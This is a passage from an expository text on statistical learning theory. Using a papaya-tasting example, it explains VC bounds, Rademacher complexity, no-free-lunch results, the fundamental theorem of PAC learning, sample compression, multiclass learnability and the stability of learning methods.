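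Several people found the lemma independently. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 version has one extra term, so it gives 4,087,976 instead of 166,751 in the example. Bottou notes that Norbert Sauer's 1972 bound is the best possible. Saharon Shelah, working with Micha Perles, needed the lemma for a problem in mathematical logic. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, Perles later forgot he had proved it and proved it again when a colleague asked him about it.

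### A second sample that nobody buys

Π(m) can't directly replace |H| in the finite-class theorem. Two thresholds that agree on every tasted papaya have the same empirical risk, but their true risks can differ because they may disagree about untasted papayas. The list of labellings also depends on the sample, and the union bound requires a list that doesn't. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by imagining a second sample of m papayas from the same market.

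Suppose some rule in the class has a gap larger than ε on the first sample. The choice of rule depends on the first sample but not on the second, so the second sample serves as a held-out set for it. The rule's error rate there is probably near its true risk. Chebyshev's inequality shows that the two are within ε/2 of each other with probability at least 1/2, provided m is at least 2/ε². When they are, the rule's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. So the probability of a gap above ε somewhere in the class is at most twice the probability that some rule's error rates on the two samples differ by ε/2 or more.

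The argument no longer involves the true risk, only the 2m papayas. The class produces at most Π(2m) labellings of them. Since the papayas' actual tastes are given, each labelling corresponds to exactly one pattern of mistakes, and rules with the same pattern have the same error rates on both samples.

The remaining randomness lies in which papayas came first. All 2m are independent draws from the same D, so exchanging a papaya from the first sample with one from the second changes no probabilities. Pair them off, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. For a given pattern of mistakes, the difference between the two error rates becomes an average of m independent terms. Each term is 0 if the rule is right about both papayas in the pair or wrong about both, and otherwise it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is at least ε/2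 away from 0 with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/8). The union bound over the patterns multiplies this by Π(2m), and the factor 2 from the first step gives

P(some h in H has |Lₛ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8)

Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all orderings of the 2m cases, whereas this version swaps pairs, but both methods give the same formula. The newcomer never has to collect the second sample, which exists only in the proof.

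The exponent is one-sixteenth of the one in Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule, so the bound is useful only for large samples. For a class of VC dimension 3, a margin ε of 0.1 and m = 10,000, the lemma allows at most about 1.3 × 10¹² labellings of the 20,000 papayas, and exp(−12.5) is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying these by the factor 4 gives a bound of about 20 million, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. With m = 50,000, the limit on labellings rises to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, but the exponential factor falls to about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, and the bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The bound falls this sharply because the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than a power of m grows. It reaches 5 per cent at about 28,300 cases.

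If Π(2m) were 2²ᵐ, it would grow faster than the exponential factor shrinks, so more data would make the bound worse. For m = 50,000 the bound would be about 10³⁰⁰⁷⁶.

The 1971 inequality can require more data than cruder methods. Counting rectangles with 64-bit edges as a finite class gave a sample size of 36,227 for a margin of 0.05, while the inequality with VC dimension 4 requires about 167,000. But the inequality's figure stays the same at any numerical precision, whereas the finite-class figure rises with every extra digit. Later proofs improved the constants and removed a logarithm, so the sample size needed for margin ε is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

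### One adjustable number, unlimited capacity

In the examples so far, the VC dimension is close to the number of adjustable numbers in a rule. Thresholds have one, intervals two and rectangles four. (A line in the plane has two, plus the choice of side.) Statisticians have long used the number of parameters as their measure of complexity, and as a rule of thumb it often works. It can also fail completely. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, presents an example by Levin and Denker, the class of rules

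"good if sin(αx) > 0"

with a single adjustable number α. Its VC dimension is infinite.

To shatter k points, we can place them at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, …, 10⁻ᵏ and set α = π × (1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over the points i that should be bad). With three points of which only the second should be bad, α is 101π. At the first point αx is 10.1π, which has the same sine as 0.1π, so the sine is positive. At the second αx is 1.01π, where the sine is negative, and at the third it is 0.101π, where the sine is positive. The same method works for any labelling. At a given point, the bad points further down the list contribute even multiples of π, which leave the sine unchanged. The point's own term, if it should be bad, adds exactly π and reverses the sign. The remaining terms add up to more than 0 but less than 0.12π, so the sine is positive unless the point's own term reverses it.

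So the digits of α store the labels one after another, and a number with unlimited digits can store unlimited labels. On a computer, α can take only finitely many values, and a class with N hypotheses can't shatter more than log₂N points. With a 64-bit α, the VC dimension is at most 64, which is still a lot for one parameter.

Even this class can't produce every labelling of every set. For example, it can't label four equally spaced points, x, 2x, 3x and 4x, as good, good, bad, good. The first two labels require αx to be between 0 and π/2, ignoring full turns. The third then requires αx to be more than π/3, which makes the sine at the fourth point negative. As with three papayas in a row, failing on one set doesn't reduce the VC dimension.

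A class can also have many parameters and a small VC dimension. The rule "good if softness is at least a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀" has a thousand adjustable numbers, but the class is still the set of thresholds, so its VC dimension is 1. This answers Ng's worry about counting parameters, because describing a class differently doesn't change its labellings.

### Matching random signs

The growth function still treats two labellings that differ on one papaya in 10,000 as two separate risks. Rademacher complexity does without the count. It measures how well the class can match pure noise, and for this it helps to write +1 for good and −1 for bad. Toss a fair coin for each of the m papayas in the sample to get random signs σ₁, …, σₘ, and find the hypothesis that agrees with them best. The class's Rademacher complexity on the sample is the expected value, over the coin tosses, of

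the maximum over h in H of (1/m) × [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ)]

Averaging this over samples too gives the Rademacher complexity of the class, Rad(H). If the best hypothesis disagrees with a share e of the signs, the expression equals 1 − 2e. A class with one rule gets half the signs wrong on average, so its complexity is 0. The class of all functions matches any signs on distinct inputs, so its complexity is 1. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in these terms and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. For the 0-or-1 loss the bound is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

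L(h) ≤ Lₛ(h) + Rad(H) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

Rudin, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, proves it in two stages. The quantity to control is the largest value of L(h) − Lₛ(h) in the class. Replacing one papaya in the sample changes this by at most 1/m, and McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to quantities other than averages, shows that such a quantity rarely strays far from its expected value. That accounts for the square root. What remains is to show that the expected value is at most Rad(H), and the second sample does this too, in a step called symmetrisation:

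1. L(h) is the expected error rate of h on a second sample. The expected largest gap is therefore at most the expected largest difference between a rule's error rates on the two samples.
2. Swapping the members of any pair changes no probabilities, so one can multiply each pair's difference in loss by a random sign without changing the expected value.
3. The signed differences split into a part for each sample. The two parts have the same expected maximum, so together they are at most twice the expected maximum of (1/m) × [σ₁ℓ₁ + … + σₘℓₘ], where ℓᵢ is the loss on case i.
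4. The loss ℓᵢ equals (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2, with the label yᵢ also written as +1 or −1. The constant averages out, and a random sign times yᵢ is still a random sign, so the expected maximum in step 3 is half of Rad(H).

The proof uses no union bound. Two rules that agree on nearly every papaya match nearly the same signs, so adding the second to the class barely raises the maximum. The number of labellings still limits the complexity, which by Massart's lemma is at most √(2 ln N/m) for a class that produces N labellings of the sample. For a class of VC dimension 3 and 10,000 cases, this is at most 0.072. The bound's confidence term adds 0.014 at 95 per cent confidence, so the gap is at most 0.086 for every rule in the class. With the same class and number of cases, the 1971 inequality couldn't rule out a gap of 0.1.

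### Linear rules with limited weights

Rademacher complexity also applies to functions that return a number instead of a verdict. Let each input x be a list of d measurements, and consider the linear functions w·x, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. Require the weights to have length ‖w‖ at most B, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and suppose every input has length at most r. For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as the vector σ₁x₁ + … + σₘxₘ and has length B. The maximum is therefore

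(B/m) × ‖σ₁x₁ + … + σₘxₘ‖

The expected length of a vector is at most the square root of its expected squared length. When we multiply out the square, each cross term contains a product σᵢσⱼ of two independent signs, whose expected value is 0. Only the squared lengths of the inputs remain, and their sum is at most mr². So

Rad(H) ≤ Br/√m

The bound does not depend on d, the number of measurements, so a papaya could have a million of them without changing it. By contrast, *Understanding Machine Learning*'s count for rectangles and the n + 1 for linear verdicts both grow with the number of measurements. (*Crash course on learning theory, part 1*, a set of lecture notes, gives 2/√m for B = r = 1 because its definition includes the factor 2 from symmetrisation.) Binghamton University's *Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class* says the VC dimension "doesn't really capture the true complexity" of such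 a class.

There is a catch. If the newcomer uses only the sign of w·x, the limit on the weights restricts nothing, since halving all the weights leaves every sign as it was. The VC dimension of these verdicts is still d. The limit matters only when the loss also takes account of how large w·x is. One such loss is 0 if w·x has the right sign and is at least 1 in size, 1 if it has the wrong sign, and in between falls off in a straight line. It is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, and it changes no faster than w·x does, so by a result called the contraction lemma its complexity is at most Br/√m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class then has a true error rate of at most

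its average loss on the sample + 2Br/√m + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

Suppose each of 10,000 cases is a vector of a million measurements with length at most 1, and the class consists of linear classifiers whose weight vectors w have length at most 5. If some w in the class classifies every case correctly with w·x at least 1 in size, its true error rate is at most 0.114 with 95 per cent confidence. The VC bounds are vacuous here because linear classifiers on a million measurements can shatter 10,000 points. But to produce every labelling with values at least 1 in size, the class would need a Rademacher complexity of at least 1, which requires weights of length 100 or more.

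If the weights have length 5, a case with a correct value of at least 1 lies at least 0.2 from the boundary between good and bad. Rudin cites a theorem by Vapnik that if all points lie in a ball of diameter D and the classifiers must leave a gap of Δ between the two kinds, the VC dimension is at most D²/Δ² (rounded up) plus 1, even if d is far larger. In the example D is 2 and Δ is 0.4, so the bound is 26 instead of a million.

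The bound can still depend on the dimension through r. People often scale each measurement separately to lie between −1 and 1, and an input with a million such measurements can have length 1,000. The term 2Br/√m is then 100, which makes the bound useless. Inputs are shorter if most measurements are zero. An article that uses 400 different words out of a vocabulary of 100,000, with each word marked 1 or 0, has length 20, whereas a full list of ones would have length about 316.

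The learner can instead limit the sum of the absolute weights, rather than their length, to B. The best w for given signs then puts all its weight on one measurement, so the class is no harder to control than 2d separate rules, one for each measurement and its negative. With measurements between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most B√(2 ln(2d)/m), or 0.054 for a million measurements, 10,000 cases and B = 1. This limit suits problems where the learner expects only a few measurements to matter. With either limit, the learner must choose B before seeing the data, as with any other limit on the class.

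### What depends on the data

The growth function and the VC dimension depend only on the class. They are defined by the worst possible arrangement of inputs, so the 1971 inequality is valid for every D but loose for most. Suppose that on some island softer papayas are always browner, in exact proportion, so that every papaya lies on one diagonal of the square. Lines then act as thresholds along the diagonal, with either side labelled positive, and they produce only 200 labellings of 100 papayas.

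| Measure, for lines in the plane | 100 papayas, no three in a row | 100 papayas on one diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hypotheses | Infinite | Infinite |
| VC dimension | 3 | 3 |
| Growth function at m = 100 | 9,902 | 9,902 |
| Labellings of these papayas | 9,902 | 200 |
| Rademacher complexity on these papayas, by Massart's lemma | At most 0.43 | At most 0.33 |

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed exactly when error rates converge uniformly under a particular D. They do so if and only if the expected base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings of a random sample, divided by the sample size m, goes to 0 as m grows. A class of infinite VC dimension can meet this condition for some D, although no sample size then works for every D. If the market sells only twelve kinds of papaya, even the class of all functions produces at most 2¹² labellings of any sample, so the ratio is at most 12/m.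 To rely on this, the newcomer would have to know that there are only twelve kinds.

The Rademacher complexity on the sample requires no such knowledge. The newcomer can replace the recorded tastes with coin tosses, run ERM and count the random labels the best rule gets wrong. Suppose that, averaged over several rounds of tossing, the best rectangle gets 48.5 per cent of 10,000 random labels wrong. The complexity is then about 0.03. Using this estimate in place of Rad(H) triples the square-root term to 0.041, so every rectangle's true risk is at most about 0.07 above its empirical risk. The 1971 inequality gives a bound of 0.18 on this gap for the same sample.

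These measures use only the inputs, not the recorded tastes. Reversing every hypothesis's verdict on the same papayas leaves the capacity of the class unchanged. The test with random labels depends on the search finding the rectangle with the lowest error on those labels. If the search misses it, the class looks more rigid than it is, and the resulting bound is too low.

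## Is rigidity necessary? Impossibility results and exceptions

The bounds so far show that a finite VC dimension is enough for ERM to succeed, because a large enough sample makes every gap small. For yes-or-no classification, a counting argument shows that no method, including ones other than ERM, can learn with a class of infinite VC dimension if the guarantee has to hold at a fixed sample size for every distribution.

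### Counting islands

Suppose an island has 200 kinds of papaya, all equally common, and papayas of the same kind taste the same. The newcomer will taste 100 papayas. Each kind is either good or bad, which gives 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, so imagine one island for each combination. Let A be any learning method, meaning any procedure that turns a list of tasted papayas and verdicts into a rule.

For a fixed list of kinds that the newcomer buys, if kind 57 is not on the list, the islands can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the taste of kind 57. The newcomer has the same experience on both, so A returns the same rule, which is right about kind 57 on one island and wrong on the other. A therefore misjudges kind 57 on half the islands, and the same is true of every other kind missing from the list. At least 100 of the 200 kinds are missing, so A's true risk, averaged over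 the islands, is at least 1/4. Because this holds for every list, A's expected true risk also averages at least 1/4 over the islands, so it must be at least 1/4 on some island.

If the true risk averages at least 1/4, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because if that probability is p, the average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This gives the no-free-lunch theorem as *Understanding Machine Learning* states it. For any method of yes-or-no classification, and any sample size m below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no mistakes but the method has a true risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a version of the proof that a computer can check.

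The constants understate the learner's average risk. A hundred purchases include repeats and leave about 121 kinds untasted, so the average risk is about 0.30. With 10,000 kinds it is at least 0.495, barely better than the 0.5 risk of guessing by coin flip. Ebtekar and colleagues do the same counting for any number of labels k. For an unseen input, each label is correct under exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data. They add that the result covers every algorithm that uses only the training data, however well it fits them.

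A learner whose class contains only the true function has a risk of 0 on the island where A fails, without tasting anything. So a learner who beats chance on untasted kinds must have favoured some islands over others from the start.

### A shattered set twice the size of the sample

The newcomer in that proof knew nothing about the island. Suppose the newcomer instead knows that the true rule belongs to a class H, which eliminates every island whose rule is not in H. If H shatters the 200 kinds, it contains a rule for each of the 2²⁰⁰ islands, so none is eliminated and the proof still holds. In general, if H shatters some set of 2m inputs, then for every learning method there is a distribution on which some member of H makes no errors but the method still fails with m cases.

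A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough to learn it. The rules "good if sin(αx) > 0" form such a class, although they have only one adjustable number, α. This holds for any method, even if the learner knows for certain that the truth has this form.

The same idea gives a lower limit when the VC dimension d is finite. Suppose H shatters d inputs, one of which is common while the other d − 1 split a probability of 8ε equally. A sample of (d − 1)/(16ε) cases contains (d − 1)/2 rare ones on average, so on average at least half of the rare inputs never appear. For the worst labelling, any method misclassifies on average at least half of these unseen inputs, so its expected error is at least 2ε. For linear classifiers on a million measurements and ε = 0.05, no method can guarantee an expected error below 10 per cent from 1.25 million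 cases.

This is consistent with the earlier bound of 0.114 from only 10,000 cases with a million measurements, because that bound required a weight vector of length 5 that classified every case correctly with a margin. No such vector exists on the hard islands.

### The fundamental theorem

The two directions together make up what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For a class H of yes-or-no rules, with the 0-or-1 loss and some technical conditions on infinite classes, these statements are equivalent:

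1. H has a finite VC dimension.
2. H has uniform convergence, at a sample size that does not depend on D.
3. Every ERM rule learns H. For any ε and δ there is a sample size, the same for every D, beyond which the returned rule's true risk is within ε of the best in H with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Some method learns H in this sense.

Statement 1 implies statement 2 by the argument that uses the growth function and the imaginary second sample. Statement 2 implies statement 3 by the chain of inequalities for hₛ and h*. Statement 3 implies statement 4 because ERM is a learning method, and statement 4 implies statement 1 by the shattered-set argument.

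The surprising step is from 4 to 3. If any method has a distribution-free guarantee for H, even a method that nobody has invented or one that returns rules outside H, then ERM has one too. Rigidity is therefore necessary in this setting, and when it holds, ERM is enough if we ignore computing time.

### How many extra cases ERM needs

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the number of cases needed. When no rule in H is perfect, every method needs at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² cases in the worst case. The upper bound for ERM has the same form. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Michel Talagrand's 1994 work removed its last logarithmic factor. For noisy data, the number of cases ERM needs in the worst case is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

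When H contains a perfect rule, the lower limit on the sample size is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, while the bound for ERM is proportional to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Some ERM rules need the extra logarithm. Let H contain every rule that calls at most 10 of the 200 kinds good, so that d = 10, and suppose that all the papayas are bad. An ERM rule can call 10 untasted kinds good, which gives it a true risk of 0.05. It can keep doing this until fewer than 10 kinds remain untasted, which takes about 600 tastings, whereas d/ε is only 200. An ERM rule that calls a kind good only after tasting a good one makes no mistakes here.

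Steve Hanneke, building on work by Hans Simon, removed the logarithm in 2016 with a method that is not ERM. It trains rules on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes their majority vote. The vote is wrong about a papaya only if at least half the rules are, so errors made by only a few rules do no harm. The combined rule may not match any single rule in H. Later researchers showed that simpler votes also work, including a majority of just three rules that fit the data.

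The range between a perfect rule and a very noisy problem remained open until August 2026. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a method whose true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

L* + C × [√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m]

where L* is the lowest true risk in H and C is a constant. No method can do better at any fixed L*, except for the constant. The best bound for ERM has an additional factor of √ln(1/L*) in the first term, which is only about 2 when the best rule errs 1 per cent of the time, and one of ln(m/d) in the second.

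These results concern rates of growth and are unsuitable for choosing a sample size, because the constant in the theorem is 200 million. For rectangles, the bound stays above 1 until the learner has more than two billion cases, even if some rectangle is perfect, whereas the calculation with four strips gave a risk below 0.02 with a thousand cases.

### Keeping four papayas out of a thousand

Rigidity can also mean that the learner needs to keep only a small part of its sample. At most four papayas determine the smallest rectangle around the good ones, so the newcomer could throw away the other 996 and still rebuild the rule. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed that this is enough to bound the rule's true risk. Once we fix which four papayas to keep, the rebuilt rectangle does not depend on the other 996, so they act as a held-out set. There are about 42 billion ways to keep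 four or fewer papayas out of a thousand. A union bound over all of them shows that, with probability at least 95 per cent, a rebuilt rectangle that fits the whole sample has a true risk below 0.028.

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds, meaning that for every class of finite VC dimension d, samples of any size can be compressed to a number of cases that depends only on d. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that it does, with a number exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to a constant times d² log² d cases, plus a short string of extra bits. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. The theorem settles the weaker of two old conjectures, that a polynomial in d is enough. The stronger one, from 1995, is that a constant times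 d is enough.

### Learning with no sample size fixed in advance

For a class of infinite VC dimension, the fundamental theorem rules out any sample size that depends only on ε and δ and suffices for every distribution D. The theorem does not apply if the sample size may also depend on D, and methods of unlimited capacity can then succeed.

The nearest-neighbour rule is the standard example. To judge a new papaya, the newcomer takes a majority vote among the k tasted papayas closest to it in colour and softness. With k = 1, the rule fits any sample without error as long as no two papayas have the same colour and softness, so its capacity is unlimited, like the lookup table's. But on the island where the table never does better than a coin toss, the rule with k = 1 errs only near the edge of the inner square. It misjudges about 3 in 100 papayas after a thousand tastings and about 1 in 100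 after ten thousand.

Noise makes a single neighbour unreliable. If one papaya in ten tastes the opposite of what its position suggests, the new papaya and its neighbour disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), although the best rule errs only 10 per cent of the time. A larger k averages out the noise. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows without limit while k/m shrinks to 0, the true risk converges to the Bayes error for every distribution. Setting k = √m meets both conditions. With 10,000 tastings, for example, it gives 100 neighbours, which is 1 per cent of the sample. As m grows, the neighbours get closer to the new papaya, so their chance of tasting good approaches its own, and the majority vote is taken over more of them.

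The rule has no rate of convergence that holds on every island. Suppose good and bad papayas alternate like the squares of a chessboard with a million squares. After a thousand tastings, the nearest tasted papaya is usually many squares away, and the rule does no better than chance. After 100 million tastings, it errs about 6 per cent of the time. For any number of tastings, there is a finer chessboard on which the rule still does no better than chance. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that for any method and any rate of convergence to 0, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method learns more slowly.

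This matters less in practice because the newcomer can still test the rule on a held-out batch, though nobody could have guaranteed a low error rate before the tasting began.

Some classes of infinite VC dimension are even quick to learn on each distribution taken separately. Suppose there are infinitely many markets, the first selling one kind of papaya, the second two kinds and so on, and the newcomer knows that all the good kinds come from a single market. This class shatters the stock of every market, so its VC dimension is infinite. If the newcomer calls good only the kinds that have already turned out good, the only mistakes are good kinds not yet tasted. There are finitely many of these, so the risk falls exponentially with the number of tastings, at a speed that depends on D. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), part of a line of work that studies rates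 of this kind, practical learning is often faster than the distribution-free theory predicts. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, completed the classification for problems with a perfect hypothesis and any countable set of labels, where the best possible rate for a class is exponential, proportional to 1/m, or arbitrarily slow.

### When there are many labels

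Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) found in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* that, even with a sample size fixed in advance, the equivalence does not carry over to more than two labels, although it had seemed natural that it would.

Their counterexample can be described using papayas with stickers. Some kinds carry a sticker and the others have none, and each sticker lists all the kinds that carry it. The newcomer has to predict whether a papaya has a sticker and, if so, which list is on it. The class H contains one hypothesis for each possible list. A single sticker in the sample identifies the correct hypothesis, because the list is printed on it. If no papaya in the sample has a sticker, the newcomer can predict that none ever will. That prediction has a large error only if stickers are common and the sample missed them all, so 60 papayas are enough for ε = δ = 0.05,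 however many kinds there are.

But another ERM rule, after a sample without stickers, predicts that every unsampled kind carries a sticker listing all the unsampled kinds. This hypothesis is in H and fits the sample perfectly. If there are really no stickers and the island has 200 equally common kinds, it mislabels about 61 per cent of papayas after 100 tastings. With unlimited kinds, for every sample size the rule has a high error on some distribution. So H is learnable, but not by every ERM rule. Uniform convergence fails too, since H contains a hypothesis with an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk above 1/2.

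Shattering can be extended to many labels in two ways, which give different dimensions for the stickers. Both start from a set of inputs and a reference labelling f. Under the graph dimension, the set is shattered if, for every part of it, some hypothesis agrees with f on that part and gives any other labels to the rest. The Natarajan dimension also fixes a second labelling g, different from f on every input, and the hypothesis must match g on the rest. For stickers the graph dimension equals the number of kinds, because f can be "no sticker" on every papaya. The Natarajan dimension is 1, because once a hypothesis puts a particular list on one papaya, its labels on all the others are fixed.

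With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂k times the Natarajan dimension. So if the number of labels is finite, one dimension is finite exactly when the other is, and every ERM rule learns any learnable class. However, one ERM rule may need more examples than another by a factor that grows with ln k. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) found such gaps even for linear classifiers, which are a common hypothesis class.

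With infinitely many labels, neither quantity determines what is learnable. Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, does. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which H contains a finite collection of labellings such that, from any labelling in the collection, one can change the label of any single input and get another labelling in the collection. With two labels, such a collection has to include every labelling, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. Pabbaraju proved in 2026 that the number of cases needed is proportional to (DS dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε when a perfect hypothesis exists, which settled a conjecture from 2014. His method takes a vote among rules that are not ERM rules. He also showed that with many labels the number of cases needed to rebuild a rule can grow with the logarithm of the sample size, which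 never happens with two labels.

### Convex losses

ERM fails more seriously in stochastic convex optimisation. Here a hypothesis is a vector w of d numbers with length at most 1. Each case supplies a loss that changes no faster than w does and is convex in w, so its graph has no separate valleys. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan (2010) showed that such problems can be learned from a number of cases that does not depend on d, although uniform convergence can fail.

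*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives a construction that one can check by hand. In d dimensions, one can choose 2^(d/6) unit vectors that are all at least 60 degrees apart. In each case, each vector is a trap with probability 1/2. The loss of w on that case is 1/2 or the largest inner product of w with a trap, whichever is larger. A hypothesis equal to one of the vectors therefore loses 1 if that vector is a trap and 1/2 if it is not. The hypothesis w = 0 loses 1/2 on every case, which is the lowest possible loss.

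Suppose d = 600 and the sample has 100 cases. The probability that any given direction is a trap in none of them is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ directions, so with probability above 1/2 at least one direction is never a trap in the sample. That direction has an empirical risk of 1/2, the minimum, so ERM may return it. On new cases it is a trap half the time, so its true risk is 3/4. The sample would have to grow in proportion to d to prevent this.

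*The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) determines how many training examples are enough for every ERM rule to generalise. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Cases needed | For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 400 million |
| Every ERM rule succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 20 million |
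| Some method succeeds | 1/ε² | 400 |

In Feldman's example ERM could also have returned w = 0, so the failure might have come from the choice among minimisers. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that ERM can fail even when there is only one minimiser. For every sample size m they constructed a problem in 6m dimensions that has a single minimiser of the empirical risk, and with probability at least 1/2 its true risk exceeds the best by a constant that does not shrink as m grows. The same holds for every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within about m^(−3/2) of the minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already had an example with a single bad minimiser, but it needed a number of dimensions exponential in m, and some near-minimisers did well. The new result answers a question Feldman had left open. It concerns specially built problems,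 and many convex problems have good minimisers.

### Stability

Unlike ERM, the methods that succeed on all these problems depend little on any single case. A method is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing one case in the sample never changes the returned hypothesis's loss on any input by more than β.

A stable method has a small generalisation gap on average, whatever the capacity of its class. Let z be a fresh case, and let S′ be the sample S with its i-th case zᵢ replaced by z. The expected true risk is the expected loss on z of the hypothesis trained on S. Since z and zᵢ come from the same distribution, swapping them leaves this expectation unchanged, so it is also the expected loss on zᵢ of the hypothesis trained on S′. The empirical risk is the average loss on the cases zᵢ of the hypothesis trained on S. S and S′ differ in one case, so the two hypotheses' losses on zᵢ differ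 by at most β, and the expected gap is therefore at most β.

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the empirical risk makes ERM stable for convex losses. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so the slight change from replacing one case can't move the minimiser far. This gives β ≤ 2/(λm). The penalty also raises the learner's empirical risk above the minimum, but by at most λ/2, because ‖w‖ is at most 1. The expected estimation error is therefore at most λ/2 + 2/(λm). With λ = 2/√m, this bound is 2/√m, which is 0.05 for 1,600 cases in any number of dimensions. In the example with the traps, any positive λ makes w = 0 the only minimiser.

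Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed this argument in 2002. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the empirical risk, can also be stable if it stops early enough. Burla and Livni compare the step size times the number of steps with the sample size m. Gradient descent is stable and succeeds on every problem of this kind when this product is about √m. Once the product reaches about m^(3/2), gradient descent gets so close to the empirical minimum on some problems that it fails, just as the empirical minimiser does.

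Uniform stability is a strict requirement when verdicts are yes or no. The lookup table has β = 1 because removing a good papaya from the sample reverses the verdict on that papaya. The smallest rectangle around the good papayas also has β = 1, because removing the papaya that fixes an edge reverses the verdict on a narrow strip. Few new papayas fall into that strip, so weaker definitions of stability, which average over cases, suit rectangles better. Using one of these, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem in Vapnik's general setting, with any bounded loss, is learnable exactly when some method is stable on average and its empirical risk approaches the minimum as the sample grows.

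Both halves of that condition are necessary. The rule "every papaya is bad" doesn't depend on the data, so it is perfectly stable, but it mislabels half the papayas on the island.

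## What rigidity does not decide: which class to choose, and whether this is Occam's razor

A class that contains only "every papaya is bad" is as rigid as a class can be, and its one rule is useless on that island. There are many rigid classes, and most of them fit any given island badly. The theorems so far give the newcomer a reason to choose a rigid class, but they don't show which one to choose.

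### Two classes of 361 functions

Ebtekar and colleagues make the point with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18 that keeps only the remainder after division by 19, so 4 × 8 = 32 becomes 13. An unknown function assigns one of these numbers to each input. A learner has seen that the function's value is 4 at input 4, 8 at input 8 and 11 at input 11, and wants to know its value at 0.

Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

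f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

fits equally well, because the product is zero at all three inputs, and it gives 9. The two functions agree at those three inputs and differ at the other 16.

The learner might have used any of three classes. The class of all cubics has 19⁴ = 130,321 members, of which 19 fit the data: the functions x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), one for each value of c. These take 19 different values at 0, so with this class the three observations are no evidence about the value there. The class of straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, in which the first two terms are fixed, each have only 19² = 361 members.

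The two small classes are equally rigid. In either one, exactly one function fits two observations at different inputs, and a third observation with a random value would agree with that function only one time in 19. In the class of lines that function is f₁, and in the cubic class it is f₂. If f₁ is the truth, the class of lines has an approximation error of 0, while every function in the cubic class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, or 84 per cent. If f₂ is the truth, the figures are reversed.

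Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic class after looking at the data, which breaks the rule that the learner must fix the class first. We can calculate how much this helped. If f₁ is the true function, some function in the cubic class fits the data at three different inputs only when the sum of the inputs leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 19, as 4 + 8 + 11 = 23 does. Of the 969 possible sets of three inputs, 51 do. A learner who had chosen the cubic class in advance would therefore have found about 95 per cent of the time that no function in it fitted the data, and would have known to drop it.

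The objection doesn't make lines the better choice in general, though. If someone chose the cubic class before seeing any data, the guarantee would cover it exactly as it covers the lines. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what, apart from our intuitions, makes one class "feel tailored" and the other not. A low degree isn't always a good sign either. A function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but the best straight line for it is the constant 0, which is wrong on 9 of the 19 inputs.

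### Relabelling every hypothesis

The cubic class is formed by adding the same function, x³ − 4x², to every line. We can do something similar to any class of papaya rules. Let g be a fixed function that assigns 0 or 1 to every papaya. For each rule h in H, let h′ be the rule that assigns the same label as h where g is 0 and the opposite label where g is 1. These new rules form the class H′.

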